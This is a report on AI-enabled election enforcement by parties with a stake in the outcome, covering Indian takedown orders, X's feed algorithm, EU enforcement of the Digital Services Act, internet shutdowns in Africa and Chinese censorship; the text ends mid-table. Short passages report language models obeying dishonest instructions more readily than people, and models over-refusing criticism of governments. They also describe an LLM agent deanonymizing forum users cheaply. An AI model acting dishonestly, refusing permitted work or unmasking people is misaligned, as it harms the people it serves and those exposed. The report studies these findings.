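# When AI-enabled enforcement is controlled by a party with a stake in the outcome

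## Enforcement at election time and the argument to be tested

Elections run on rules about who may vote, what campaigns may say and where crowds may gather. Enforcement means applying a rule to a particular person or post, with a consequence such as removal, arrest or loss of registration. In AI-enabled enforcement, software picks the targets, takes the action, or does both. Ministries, police forces, election commissions and social media companies all use it, and some of them answer to people whose jobs depend on the election result. Enforcement by an interested party is an older problem than deepfakes and machine-made propaganda, which have drawn most of the public worry about AI and elections. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), a survey of the field for the Carnegie Endowment, cites scholars who think that worry "overblown" so far, since the damage in 2024 fell short of what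 people had feared.

During India's 2024 general election, for example, the Jharkhand state branch of the Congress party, the main opposition, posted a doctored video of Amit Shah, the home minister and a leader of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The caption, reproduced in The Statesman's *Jharkhand Congress X account withheld over Amit Shah fake video case*, claimed that Shah had promised to abolish caste and tribal quotas if the BJP formed another government. A cybercrime unit in Shah's ministry recommended a block. On 2 May the IT ministry, also controlled by the BJP, issued its final order to X, formerly Twitter, and the branch's entire account became unavailable in India. The unit had also complained to the Delhi Police, who summoned the branch's chief. Outlook India reported the chief's protest that "the election campaign is at its peak".

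The block was supposed to end with the election. X was still withholding the account in December, according to South Asia Times' *India: Congress Alleges Pressure to Remove Tweet on Amit Shah's Remarks*, a reprint of a Hindustan Times report. The same report describes a contrasting case from that November. On the eve of a state election in Maharashtra, the BJP's official account posted four voice notes linking an opposition politician to a bitcoin fraud. Fact-checkers identified them as fakes, but neither the election authorities nor the state police acted on their own initiative. The comparison is imperfect because the bodies that had acted in May were ministries, not election authorities or state police.

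A neutral official might well have wanted the Shah video removed, because it was fake, but would have had less reason to block the whole account or to leave the block in place for half a year after the vote. The committee that approved the order did discuss whether to block only the post. Nothing in the reports suggests that software chose the target. Officials did the work by hand, so the case is a useful baseline for asking what software adds.

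### Removing posts, finding people, questioning registrations

Software removes speech in two main ways, which make different kinds of errors. The simpler one is copy-matching. A platform computes a short string, called a hash, from a banned image or video, stores it, and compares it with the hash of every new upload. If the hashes match, the upload is a copy. Exact hashing almost never mistakes one file for another, but anyone can evade it by changing a single pixel. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures. For example, with 64-bit hashes, a platform might treat two images as the same if they differ in ten bits or fewer. This catches resized and recompressed copies, but it occasionally also flags a different picture.

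Exact matching requires almost no judgement after the first decision about what goes on the banned list. The software applies that decision to every copy regardless of context, because a clip has the same hash in an attack advertisement and in a journalist's archive. India's current rule uses this design. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) explains that a single takedown order (an official instruction to a platform to remove or block content) triggers an automated sweep for identical copies.

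A classifier deals with posts that nobody has seen before. Engineers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled, for instance as threats or not threats, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. The model then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that more closely resemble the labelled violations. (Some newer systems instead give a language model the rule in plain words and use its output to classify the post.) Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a post as a violation. A false positive is a lawful post that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is an unlawful post that scores below it. The same terms apply to faces and voter records, where a false positive is an innocent person or an eligible voter whom the system flags.

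In a hypothetical example, a platform screens 100,000 lawful posts and 100 posts that give false voting instructions. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier catches 95 of the 100 false posts and wrongly flags 500 lawful ones, or one in 200. The platform therefore removes 595 posts, and 84% of them are lawful, even though the classifier was right about 99.5% of the lawful posts. At a threshold of 0.9, it might catch only 80 of the false posts while flagging 50 lawful ones. Then 38% of the removals are mistakes, and 20 false posts stay up. For a given classifier, fewer errors of one kind generally mean more of the other, so whoever sets the threshold decides which errors to accept. If that person is an official whose opponents wrote most of the 500 wrongly flagged posts, the official has little reason to raise the threshold.

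Face recognition uses scores in the same way. The software finds a face in a picture, straightens and crops it, and passes it through a neural network that turns it into a list of several hundred numbers. The network is trained so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The software compares this list with every list in a database, such as passport photographs or a police watchlist, and reports the entries whose similarity score exceeds the threshold. An officer is then supposed to check these candidates.

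The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search for one protester's face among ten million photographs will return ten false matches on average. If the protester isn't in the database, every match is wrong. Identification becomes tracking when the operator links matches from many cameras, or adds data from number-plate readers and phones. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) covers face recognition alongside phone extraction, spyware and social media monitoring, and police can combine all of these against the same person.

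The human check is weaker in practice than on paper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, face recognition vans in Britain and Sfera, a surveillance system in Russia. It identifies "weak user compliance that nullifies human oversight mechanisms" as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices, and finds such features in both democracies and autocracies, in varying configurations. The study relies on public documents about partly secret systems, and its six cases were chosen in part because documents existed, so it can show that a weakness occurs under both kinds of government but not how common it is.

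Screening a voter roll is a problem of record linkage, which means deciding whether two entries, on the same list or on different lists, belong to one person. The software first standardizes date formats and spellings, then compares pairs of records field by field. If a field agrees with probability *m* when both records belong to the same person and *u* when they belong to different people, agreement on that field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. Agreement on sex adds only about 1, because sex agrees in nearly all same-person pairs but also in half of different-person pairs. Date of birth might agree in 95% of same-person pairs and one in 20,000 different-person pairs, so agreement on it adds about 14. Disagreement subtracts points by a similar formula, and a pair whose total passes a threshold counts as a match.

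In a large electorate, many different voters share both a name and a birth date. If 20,000 voters in one state have the same name, they form about 200 million pairs. With a one in 20,000 chance that any pair shares a birth date, about 10,000 pairs will match on both. Software that compared only names and birth dates would wrongly report these pairs as duplicate registrations.

Whether a match counts against a voter depends on the list officials use. A match with a register of deaths does, but if officials compare the roll with an older roll or a citizenship list, the voter is flagged when no match is found. Every link the software fails to make then casts doubt on an eligible person. It can miss a link because the same Bengali surname appears as Mukherjee on one list and Mukhopadhyay on another. In one such exercise, officials revising West Bengal's rolls removed up to 9.1 million names,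 nearly 12% of the electorate, shortly before the state election of April 2026, according to International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* (2026). Those names included dead, absent and duplicate voters, so the figure is not a count of errors.

### Who runs these systems, and when they should

Ministries and police forces are the obvious operators. The Wire, citing court filings reviewed by Reuters, reports that Indian authorities told X to take down roughly 1,400 posts and accounts from March 2024 to June 2025, and that over 70% of the notices came from the cybercrime unit under Shah. Whichever party holds office seems to use it in the same ways. In Kerala, the Congress-led state government had 15,627 posts and links critical of the chief minister and other ministers removed, according to IANS's *Amid Rahul's democracy jibes at Centre* (2026).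 Police in West Bengal, then under the Trinamool Congress, asked X to withhold posts about one of that party's members of parliament, and the BJP objected, according to Lokmat Times' *BJP questions Bengal Police's notice to 'X' seeking withholding of posts*.

Platforms run most of the software that removes posts, and they have interests of their own. The main one is keeping safe harbour, their legal immunity for what users post, which they can lose by disobeying certain orders. In August 2026 Meta briefly took down a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and a parliamentary committee warned that the company could lose that protection unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised (Hindustan Times, *Meta warned of 'safe harbour' protection loss over Modi reel row*, 2026). A company would probably treat a mistake about the prime minister's posts as more serious than one about a local activist's.

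Electoral bodies, the commissions, courts and offices that run or supervise elections, also give orders. In April 2024 India's Election Commission had X remove four posts for breaching the campaign code. One was by a leader of the BJP, the national ruling party, according to The News Minute's *X removes 'Bond Chor: Narendra Modi' post by AAP on ECI's order*. The others were by the Aam Aadmi Party, Andhra Pradesh's ruling party and the politician Chandrababu Naidu. Two years later the commission told police to act over an offensive post about Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and an opponent of the BJP, according to Rediff's *EC orders action over offensive social media post targeting Mamata* (2026). These five posts show the commission acting against the BJP's side and on behalf of its rivals, though they are far too few to establish that the commission is neutral.

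Some of this work is clearly worth doing. A post under a forged election commission logo that gives the wrong polling date causes people to miss their chance to vote, and a removal order that arrives after the polls close is useless. Threats against candidates or poll workers and the impersonation of official accounts are just as urgent. Speed and automatic copy-matching help in such cases because the harm spreads by copying. Alt News (2026) reports that, by the government's count, Indian authorities sent platforms some 298,000 links for removal between March and July 2026, and that around 51,000 of them came from the cybercrime unit and concerned scams.

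However, it is unclear what share of the total served legitimate purposes. Ghosh, writing in The Indian Express, reviewed 91 notices that the home ministry sent to X over about 20 months and found that only 14 alleged crimes such as impersonating official accounts, promoting betting apps or circulating child abuse material. More than half of the links in the notices fell under "disturbing public order", a phrase broad enough to cover both real incitement and ordinary criticism. During the two main months of the 2024 election, the ministry flagged at least 761 links to X and, according to Scroll, it cited election law for 198 of them. We can't tell from these figures how many of the orders a neutral official would have signed.

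### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about AI-enabled enforcement at election time goes from "the government can delete posts" to "the government can't lose". That step requires five premises, which people usually don't spell out.

1. **Stake and control.** The enforcer's own office, income, legal safety or freedom depends on who wins, and the enforcer has the power to set the system's rules, target lists and thresholds, or to command those who do.
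2. **Automation.** Software removes limits that held human enforcers back, such as the cost of staff, the time each case takes and the chance that someone refuses an order.
3. **Tilt.** The enforcer's use of the system hurts challengers more than it hurts the incumbent, the person or party now holding office.
4. **Duration.** The advantage lasts beyond a single campaign and makes the incumbent harder to remove by ordinary means, which is what political scientists call entrenchment.
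5. **Failed safeguards.** Electoral bodies and courts don't correct the advantage, or correct it too late to matter.

If all five premises hold in some country, an incumbent there can use AI-enabled enforcement to become hard to remove. The conclusion depends on every premise, so the argument is weaker than it seems when told quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. Any one premise can also be false while the others are true.

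A party can have a stake in enforcement without controlling it. In December 2024 Shah's cybercrime unit told X that a clip Congress had posted of Shah speaking in parliament broke the law. Journalists compared the clip with the official recording and found it unaltered, according to South Asia Times, and X left it up. The second premise is weak wherever older methods were already enough. Officials silenced the Jharkhand branch with a complaint, a committee and a letter. If a ministry needs to silence only a few dozen accounts, software adds little.

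The third premise fails if the errors affect everyone, or if the action comes too late. The removal of Modi's video is a small example of a system acting against the side that supposedly benefits from it. In May 2026 Instagram temporarily blocked a video posted by Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, and the IT ministry denied responsibility for the block. An aide to Gandhi told The Week that the video had drawn 12 million views in under an hour before it was blocked (*Why Instagram blocked Rahul Gandhi's post featuring Vijay's swearing-in*, 2026). A block that late may draw more attention to the post than it prevents.

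Even a real tilt can fade as blocks expire, campaigns move to other platforms, or voters who resent the censorship punish the government that ordered it. The fourth premise would then fail even though the first three were true. The fifth depends heavily on timing. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that the youth wing of Congress has asked the Delhi High Court to strike down India's automated removal rule, and that the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027. The state elections that worry the party are due early that year, so even if it wins the case, it may already have campaigned under the rule.

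## What counts as having a stake and being in control

The first premise of the argument draws on an old rule that no man can be judge in his own cause. According to Orth (2023), the rule appeared more than 1,500 years ago in the Corpus Juris Civilis, a compilation of Roman law. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610. A college of physicians claimed legal power to fine or imprison anyone who practised medicine without a licence, and it apparently kept part of the fines. Edward Coke, the chief justice, objected that the college's officers were "judges, ministers, and parties" at the same time.

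*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012), a critique of the rule that no one should judge their own case, quotes two reasons Thomas Hobbes gave for the rule. The first is that people act for their own benefit, so they judge their own disputes badly. The second is that even if someone could judge fairly, equality would require giving the other side the same privilege. This second reason applies even without evidence of a wrong decision. In India, for example, the governing party controls the home ministry's cybercrime unit during election campaigns, and opposition parties don't get an equal turn.

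In the first premise, a stake is what the enforcer personally stands to gain or lose from the result, and control is power over the system's settings or over the people who choose them. Outsiders can often establish both before anyone votes, by looking at who is on the ballot, who appoints whom and who signs the orders. Bias is a tendency to treat one side worse, and outsiders can detect it only from decisions, usually many of them. Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a legal version of this distinction, in which impartiality is a tribunal's approach to its cases and independence is the structure that secures it.

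Errors can happen without a stake or bias. For example, software that can't match two spellings of a Bengali surname will flag the same voters no matter who runs it. The stake matters once someone notices the pattern and has to decide whether to fix it before the vote.

In this report, a person has a stake in an outcome if it would have personal consequences for them. Merely preferring one result doesn't count, because every voter would then have a stake and the word would be useless. Party membership is a poor guide to who has a stake. A police chief who belongs to no party but will face a corruption trial if the government changes has a large one, while a retired party member who volunteers at a polling station has almost none. Lawyers have extended the maxim that no one should judge their own case to cover judges with money or relatives involved, and even judges who merely appear to have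 an interest. The definition used here does not include the mere appearance of an interest.

### Four positions

Stake and control overlap most when a government with an interest in the outcome gives the orders itself. The block on the Jharkhand Congress account, for example, began in Amit Shah's own ministry, so nobody needed to persuade or threaten an outside body.

A body whose members the government appoints has a less direct stake. Its members aren't on the ballot, but their reappointment or next job may depend on who wins. Vermeule cites evidence that US presidents typically control policy at formally independent agencies by the end of their first term, partly because they appoint people whose views are predictable. Governments can also influence a body by removing members. In 2011 Arizona's Republican governor and state senate fired the chair of an independent commission that drew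 electoral districts, and the governor accused the chair of favouring Democrats. Open confrontations like this are rare, but members who know they could lose their posts may avoid provoking one. India's Election Commission and Brazil's electoral court are in this position to the extent that a government can choose or remove their members.

A company that obeys government orders so that it can keep safe harbour or access to a market, as Meta does in India, has an unusual interest. It loses money if it disobeys whoever is in office, but not necessarily if the incumbent loses, so it would probably serve the next government just as readily. Strictly speaking, the stake belongs to the government, which controls the company's software to the extent that its threats are credible. The company still makes some choices, such as how low to set an enforcement threshold to avoid trouble.

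Finally, the owner of a platform may back a candidate. The owner can change the platform's software without any state power. An AI company could be in a similar position if its future regulation depends on an election. Owners have a stake if they would gain or lose something depending on who wins, so a billionaire who likes a candidate but gains nothing from the result does not have one.

### X under Elon Musk

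Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X, and publicly endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. He also runs SpaceX, which sells rocket launches to the US government, so who is president affects his income. By mid-2024, X's owner therefore had a stake in the presidential election and control of the platform.

It is less clear that the platform's feed is a form of enforcement. X's "For you" feed selects and orders posts for each user, and a post that drops down the feed loses readers even if nobody has judged that it broke a rule. Demoting a post for breaking a rule is enforcement, but ranking posts by how many people are likely to react to them is closer to editing a newspaper. Both can do similar damage to a challenger, though a court or regulator would have trouble finding a decision to overturn when the damage comes from ranking by likely reactions.

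Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues audited X's feed in 2023 without the company's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Several hundred American users ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their algorithmic feed and the first 100 in their chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. The researchers used language-processing software to label about 268,500 posts from each. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%), only slightly more liberal posts (33% versus 32%), and far fewer posts by news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%). The shares of posts by conservative activists and by liberal activists were each about three points higher.

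In an experiment, the same team paid 4,965 active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. In this group, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up considering the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Their party identification didn't change. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching moved answers 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, which is small but unlikely to be chance.

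Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no detectable effect on their politics. This is probably because the algorithm had already led them to follow new accounts, which they continued to see after switching it off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of the comparison group. The new follows could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. This matters for entrenchment because changing a feed back after an election might not undo its effects from the campaign. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

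The experiment recorded opinions rather than votes, and the changes came mostly from Republicans and independents. A bigger problem with blaming the owner is that the experiment took place about a year before Musk's endorsement. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. An algorithm that simply promotes popular posts could produce such a tilt without anyone intending it. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

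The study measured a tilt in a feed whose owner has both a stake and control, but nothing in it connects the tilt to the stake. It suggests that an owner who wanted to use the feed politically could do so. In another independent experiment that the study cites, researchers moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds and changed how those people felt about the opposing party. Outsiders would struggle to detect an owner doing this, because X can change its algorithm at any time without telling them.

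### The European Commission and the Digital Services Act

X is also the target of enforcement in the second hard case. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires platforms to deal with illegal content and the largest ones to reduce risks to elections, among other things. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it against those large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. The Commission issued its first DSA fine to X in December 2025.

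Two months later, staff of the Republican-majority US House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). The report accuses the Commission of a decade-long campaign to suppress "narratives that threaten the European Commission's power", which amounts to accusing it of having a stake. *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* (Nuttall, 2026) reports that the alleged pressure included demands ahead of elections in Romania, Slovakia and Moldova. The Commission called the allegations "pure nonsense".

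The committee has real evidence of control, much of it from company documents it obtained by subpoena. In 2023, Google employees wrote in internal emails that they didn't "really have a choice" about joining the Commission's supposedly voluntary initiatives on disinformation. In 2024, TikTok changed its worldwide rules to cover, for example, "misinformation that undermines public trust", and described the changes in an internal document as mainly meant to comply with the DSA. The Commission sometimes also raised individual items. In 2022, it asked platforms to explain in writing why an American film about vaccines was still available, and YouTube removed the film.

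The committee also emphasizes an EU forum's 2023 handbook for moderators, which lists "populist rhetoric" and "political satire". According to its title, the handbook covers borderline content in relation to violent extremism, so the list is less damning than it looks on its own. Still, it includes "anti-government/anti-EU" content, and incumbents rarely post against their own government. A moderation rule based on this category would mainly affect challengers, even if officials applied it honestly.

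The evidence of a stake is much weaker. Commissioners don't stand in national elections. Each member state's government proposes one of the 27, so a change of government might deny one commissioner a second term. Moldova isn't a member, so its government proposes none. The Commission as an institution may well prefer pro-European governments, but under the definition that is a preference rather than a stake. The national regulators that share enforcement of the DSA deserve closer attention on this point because the governments that designate them stand in national elections, although EU law requires the regulators to be independent.

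An official with no stake in the outcome can also misuse control. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, wrote to Musk before Musk's live interview with Trump on X and threatened to make full use of the EU's "toolbox" against the platform. Neither his office nor his income depended on the American election. According to the committee, the Commission described the letter as unapproved. Breton resigned soon afterwards.

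The accusers have interests too, since the committee's majority belongs to Trump's party. The House Judiciary Committee's Democratic minority had already disputed an earlier version of the accusation in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which argues that the law makes platforms remove illegal content much as US law does for child sexual abuse material and pirated works. That is a reasonable defence of the statute, but it doesn't address the emails about pressure to join voluntary codes on lawful speech. The Commission has a good deal of control, but the published evidence suggests it has little personal stake in any one national election. It is therefore a weak example of the first premise, though its control is a reason to check what its officials ask platforms to do.

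### What control adds: internet shutdowns in Africa

Every incumbent who stands for re-election has a stake, so comparing incumbents with different amounts of control can show what control contributes. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) made a similar comparison across 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Governments can rarely turn off the internet themselves and have to get service providers to do it, so Freyburg and Garbe tested whether majority state ownership of at least one provider makes this easier. Shutdowns included total blackouts, blocks on major platforms such as WhatsApp, and deliberate slowdowns.

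The researchers coded each election for state ownership, autocracy and violence by people outside the government, and looked for combinations that always went with a shutdown. Of the ten shutdowns, six took place in autocracies with a state-owned provider, and every election in that group had a shutdown. The other four took place where the state had no majority stake but the election was violent. None of the 14 elections with a democratic government and a state-owned provider had a shutdown.

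These results fit the idea that state ownership makes shutdowns easier, but the comparison that would test it covers only the 11 elections that the study codes as autocratic. Shutdowns accompanied all six with a state-owned provider and three of the five without one. If ownership made no difference, both elections without shutdowns would fall in the second group by chance about 18% of the time. Shutdowns varied much more with regime type, with nine in the 11 autocratic elections and one in the 22 democratic ones. The one in a democracy was in Gabon, which other indices class as an autocracy. Two of the ten shutdowns are also hard to link to elections, because they occurred in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, which disrupt the internet so often.

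A government can control internet access without owning the providers, as long as it has enough leverage over enough of them. Uganda had eight licensed providers in 2016, and the government did not own a majority of any of them. On polling day it ordered them to block the main social media platforms, and the major ones, including MTN and Airtel, complied. Vodafone Uganda, which belonged mainly to British and Dutch companies, stayed connected. The Republic of Congo had only three providers, all privately owned, and still had a shutdown. Governments can make obedience a condition of a licence, and a company that hopes to expand in a country has reasons to stay on good terms with its rulers.

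### Why a stake doesn't always produce bias

In those 14 democratic elections, governments with an interest in the result could have used a provider to shut off the internet, but they left it on. This is consistent with Vermeule's case against the maxim, which is that constitutions violate it constantly and are often right to do so. Legislators set their own pay, agencies judge cases they have brought, and judges rule on requests to remove them from a case.

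Some of these conflicts are unavoidable because somebody must have the last word. If a court reviews the home ministry's takedown orders, the court decides how far its own power extends. Other conflicts can be avoided, but avoiding them has drawbacks. People with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to learn about the subject, so excluding them can mean excluding the experts. A cybercrime unit probably knows more about phone scams than any judge. Excluding people from a decision can also make them dependent on whoever decides instead. When the American constitution's drafters debated who should pay members of Congress, Alexander Hamilton warned that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid", and the convention let Congress set its own salaries. An electoral body might want to run its own budget for the same reason. An official with something to gain may also act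 sooner than one without a stake.

Vermeule concludes that pointing to a conflict of interest is never enough, and that one must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable and what would be lost by avoiding it. This is correct, so the first premise alone is not a case against an incumbent. But the drawbacks Vermeule describes are small for the decisions that matter most here. A ministry's expertise in fraud is a good reason to let it report scam accounts to platforms. But a court or an electoral body can read an opposition post as well as a minister can, so that expertise is a poor reason to let the ministry choose which of those posts to remove.

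Two of Vermeule's examples also suggest when self-judging becomes dangerous. Several of the drafters thought it safe for Congress to set its own pay, perhaps because voters would easily see the amount. Takedown orders are often confidential, so voters can't judge them in the same way. In the second example, local tennis tournaments save money by letting players call their own lines in the early rounds. Players have a reason to be fair because an opponent can retaliate, but they make more self-serving calls as the match nears its end. An incumbent who expects to be prosecuted after losing office similarly has less reason to be fair.

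The most direct evidence that a partisan interest can be harmless comes from the United States, where many counties elect the person who runs their elections, usually called the clerk, on a party ticket. *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson, 2023) covers 5,880 clerk elections in 21 states from 1998 to 2018. It focuses on counties where a Democrat barely won or barely lost the clerk's office, because Democratic counties tend to favor Democrats for both clerk and president, which would distort a simple comparison of Democratic and Republican clerks. Counties with such close results should be alike in other respects, so a higher Democratic presidential vote where the Democrat barely won would be the clerk's doing.

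They found no jump. Their main estimate of the clerk's effect rounds to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, and they put the typical advantage below 0.4 points. Turnout was also about the same under clerks of either party. The test could miss a one-point effect, or a large effect in a few counties, and either could decide a close state. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that party officials routinely tilt the elections they run.

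The study challenges the first premise less than it seems to. A clerk in Indiana keeps the same job and salary whichever party wins the presidency, so the study mostly tests party membership combined with control. It doesn't measure whether clerks favour themselves in their own re-election races, where their stake is direct. Ferrer and colleagues also mention research on Ukraine, which found that parties that control election committees gain a few percentage points.

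It is uncertain why the clerks behave so evenly. Fear of losing the next election doesn't seem to be the main reason, because Indiana clerks who couldn't run again were no more partisan than those who could, although that comparison covered only 66 counties. In surveys, Democratic and Republican clerks agree more about how to run elections than ordinary members of their parties do. Clerks also have only weak tools for favoring their party. If a clerk moves a polling place, many voters find another way to vote, and most of the states in the study require officials from both parties at the polls.

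An incumbent with a well-targeted takedown system, a personal fear of prosecution and no duty to publish orders would have few of these restraints. The need for many people to cooperate might still be one. A party that wanted to tilt an American presidential election through election clerks would have to recruit officials in many counties, any of whom could refuse or talk to a reporter. Uganda's government similarly needed eight companies to cooperate, and not all of them did.

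## What automation changes about enforcement

China is a good place to check the argument's second premise, that software removes limits human enforcers faced, because its internet companies censored by hand for years before automating much of the work. Since China has no competitive national elections, researchers can study how automation changed censorship there, but not how it would affect votes.

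### Cost

The social network Weibo based its censors in Tianjin, where rents were low and nearby universities supplied graduates it could hire cheaply, according to China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026). Still, every extra post they had to review took up some of their time. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the exiled Hong Kong politician Law (2026) explains that by 2023 China had over a billion internet users, and the big platforms had turned to software because human reviewers couldn't keep up.

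Finding the person behind an anonymous account used to take far more work than deleting a post. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had posted, without names or links, and had it search the web for each user. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification, for work that could take a human investigator hours. The researchers could check the answers because these users had all linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. People who are that open are probably easier to find than people who are hiding.

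The agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change was the price. Police who once reserved such searches for a few important suspects could afford to run one on everyone who comments on a candidate's page.

Making each enforcement action cheaper may not reduce the total cost of enforcement. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's spending on "stability maintenance", its term for domestic security. Taiwanese researchers estimated that spending at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget. Software does the first scan, but people still judge the ambiguous cases, so more scanning can mean more work for them.

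### Who can refuse or leak

People are also unreliable. Rundlett argues in *Deliver the Vote! Micromotives and Macrobehavior in Electoral Fraud* that local operatives commit most electoral fraud and tend to deliver too much or too little of it. An operative who is rewarded only if the incumbent wins has the most reason to cheat when victory already looks certain, and the least when the incumbent needs help. Companies can be just as unreliable. In *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, Miller (2018) attributes much of the criticism that survives on Chinese platforms to companies whose interests differ from the state's.

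Other enforcers disclose their orders. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *The business of censorship* (2016) describes a Weibo censor who came to find the job "maleficent", quit, and gave the organization the orders for each day and night shift.

Suppose each person involved in a dishonest operation has a 1% chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one refuses or leaks is over 99%. If software cuts the number to ten, the chance falls to just under 10%. Some people are always needed, because software still requires engineers and someone to supply the target lists, and a leaked settings file could reveal more than a single censor's shift orders would. Armed officers and jailers are harder to replace, and replacing them with AI would require systems far more capable than this software.

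*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models carried out dishonest instructions more often than people did. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls, with higher reports earning the writer more money. Some writers asked for a six every time. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to language models, then ran a similar experiment on reporting income for tax. People carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%.

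Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stakes were a few cents. A police officer who could lose their career might refuse less often than the participants did. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions, but a minister who wanted a dishonest result would have no reason to add one.

### Where the discretion goes

An officer handling cases one by one can notice that a post is satire and leave it up. With a classifier, somebody effectively decided months earlier whether to remove such a post, for example by labelling similar jokes as insults to officials or by setting a low threshold for flagging posts. Law describes leaked documents about censorship systems that China exports, in which software flags suspicious users and analysts adjust its sensitivity. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026),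 China's internet regulator has also required large platforms since March 2022 to register details of their recommendation algorithms and report changes. A government that supervises the settings has less need to check individual decisions.

Settings can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it. Before Amsterdam fully introduced a program to detect welfare fraud, developers found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, as Sania and colleagues report. The city abandoned the program after a series of bias audits. Its officials had little to gain from the error, unlike an incumbent whose software wrongly flags opposition voters.

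Much of the discretion in a language model is exercised during training. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models would write flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that tolerate criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. This doesn't prove that any government asked for the difference, and probably no employee decided to refuse a particular poem. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models also routinely refuse to help people get around rules, including rules that an illegitimate authority imposed.

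### Speed and deniability

Human censors were already quick. A leaked notice from Sina, Weibo's parent company, required them to delete "harmful" posts within five minutes, according to CPJ's *Challenged in China*. But they had lapses. A study reported by China Digital Times found that deletions dipped around 7 pm, during the national news, and again in the early morning. Software has no such gaps, and it can block a message before anyone reads it. In September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about immortality. According to Law, a WeChat user joked about it to a colleague, but the message never arrived.

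Appeals haven't sped up as much as enforcement, because people still have to hear them. During the pandemic, Chinese health apps gave everyone a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine a person to their home. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. An agency can also speed up its checks by making them less thorough. Sania and colleagues cite investigations of Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended targets in Gaza. The investigations found that analysts spent only 20 seconds checking whether each target was male.

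Software also makes intent easier to deny. In two other experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. Among people who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% asked for honest reports when they wrote explicit rules, about 50% when they chose the training examples, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. An official who asks for "more detections" is in much the same position as someone setting the dial.

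After a bad outcome, observers may also be more lenient toward someone who delegated the task if the delegate was a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an experiment on blame, suggests this, but the evidence is weak because the margin of error for the effect includes zero.

Misuse is harder to deny when many cases form a pattern. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A single red code could have had an innocent explanation, but red codes for so many customers of troubled banks were much harder to explain. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. That evidence only helps if someone outside the government can get it.

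### A district of 200,000 voters

A hypothetical election shows how these changes could affect a result. In a district of 200,000 voters, 101,000 favour the challenger and 99,000 favour the incumbent. Before the vote, software checks the electoral roll and flags 12% of the challenger's supporters and 6% of the incumbent's. Flagged voters can't vote until an official clears them, and officials fail to clear 40% of the flagged voters on each side by polling day. Everyone else votes.

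| | Challenger | Incumbent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supporters | 101,000 | 99,000 |
| Flagged | 12,120 | 5,940 |
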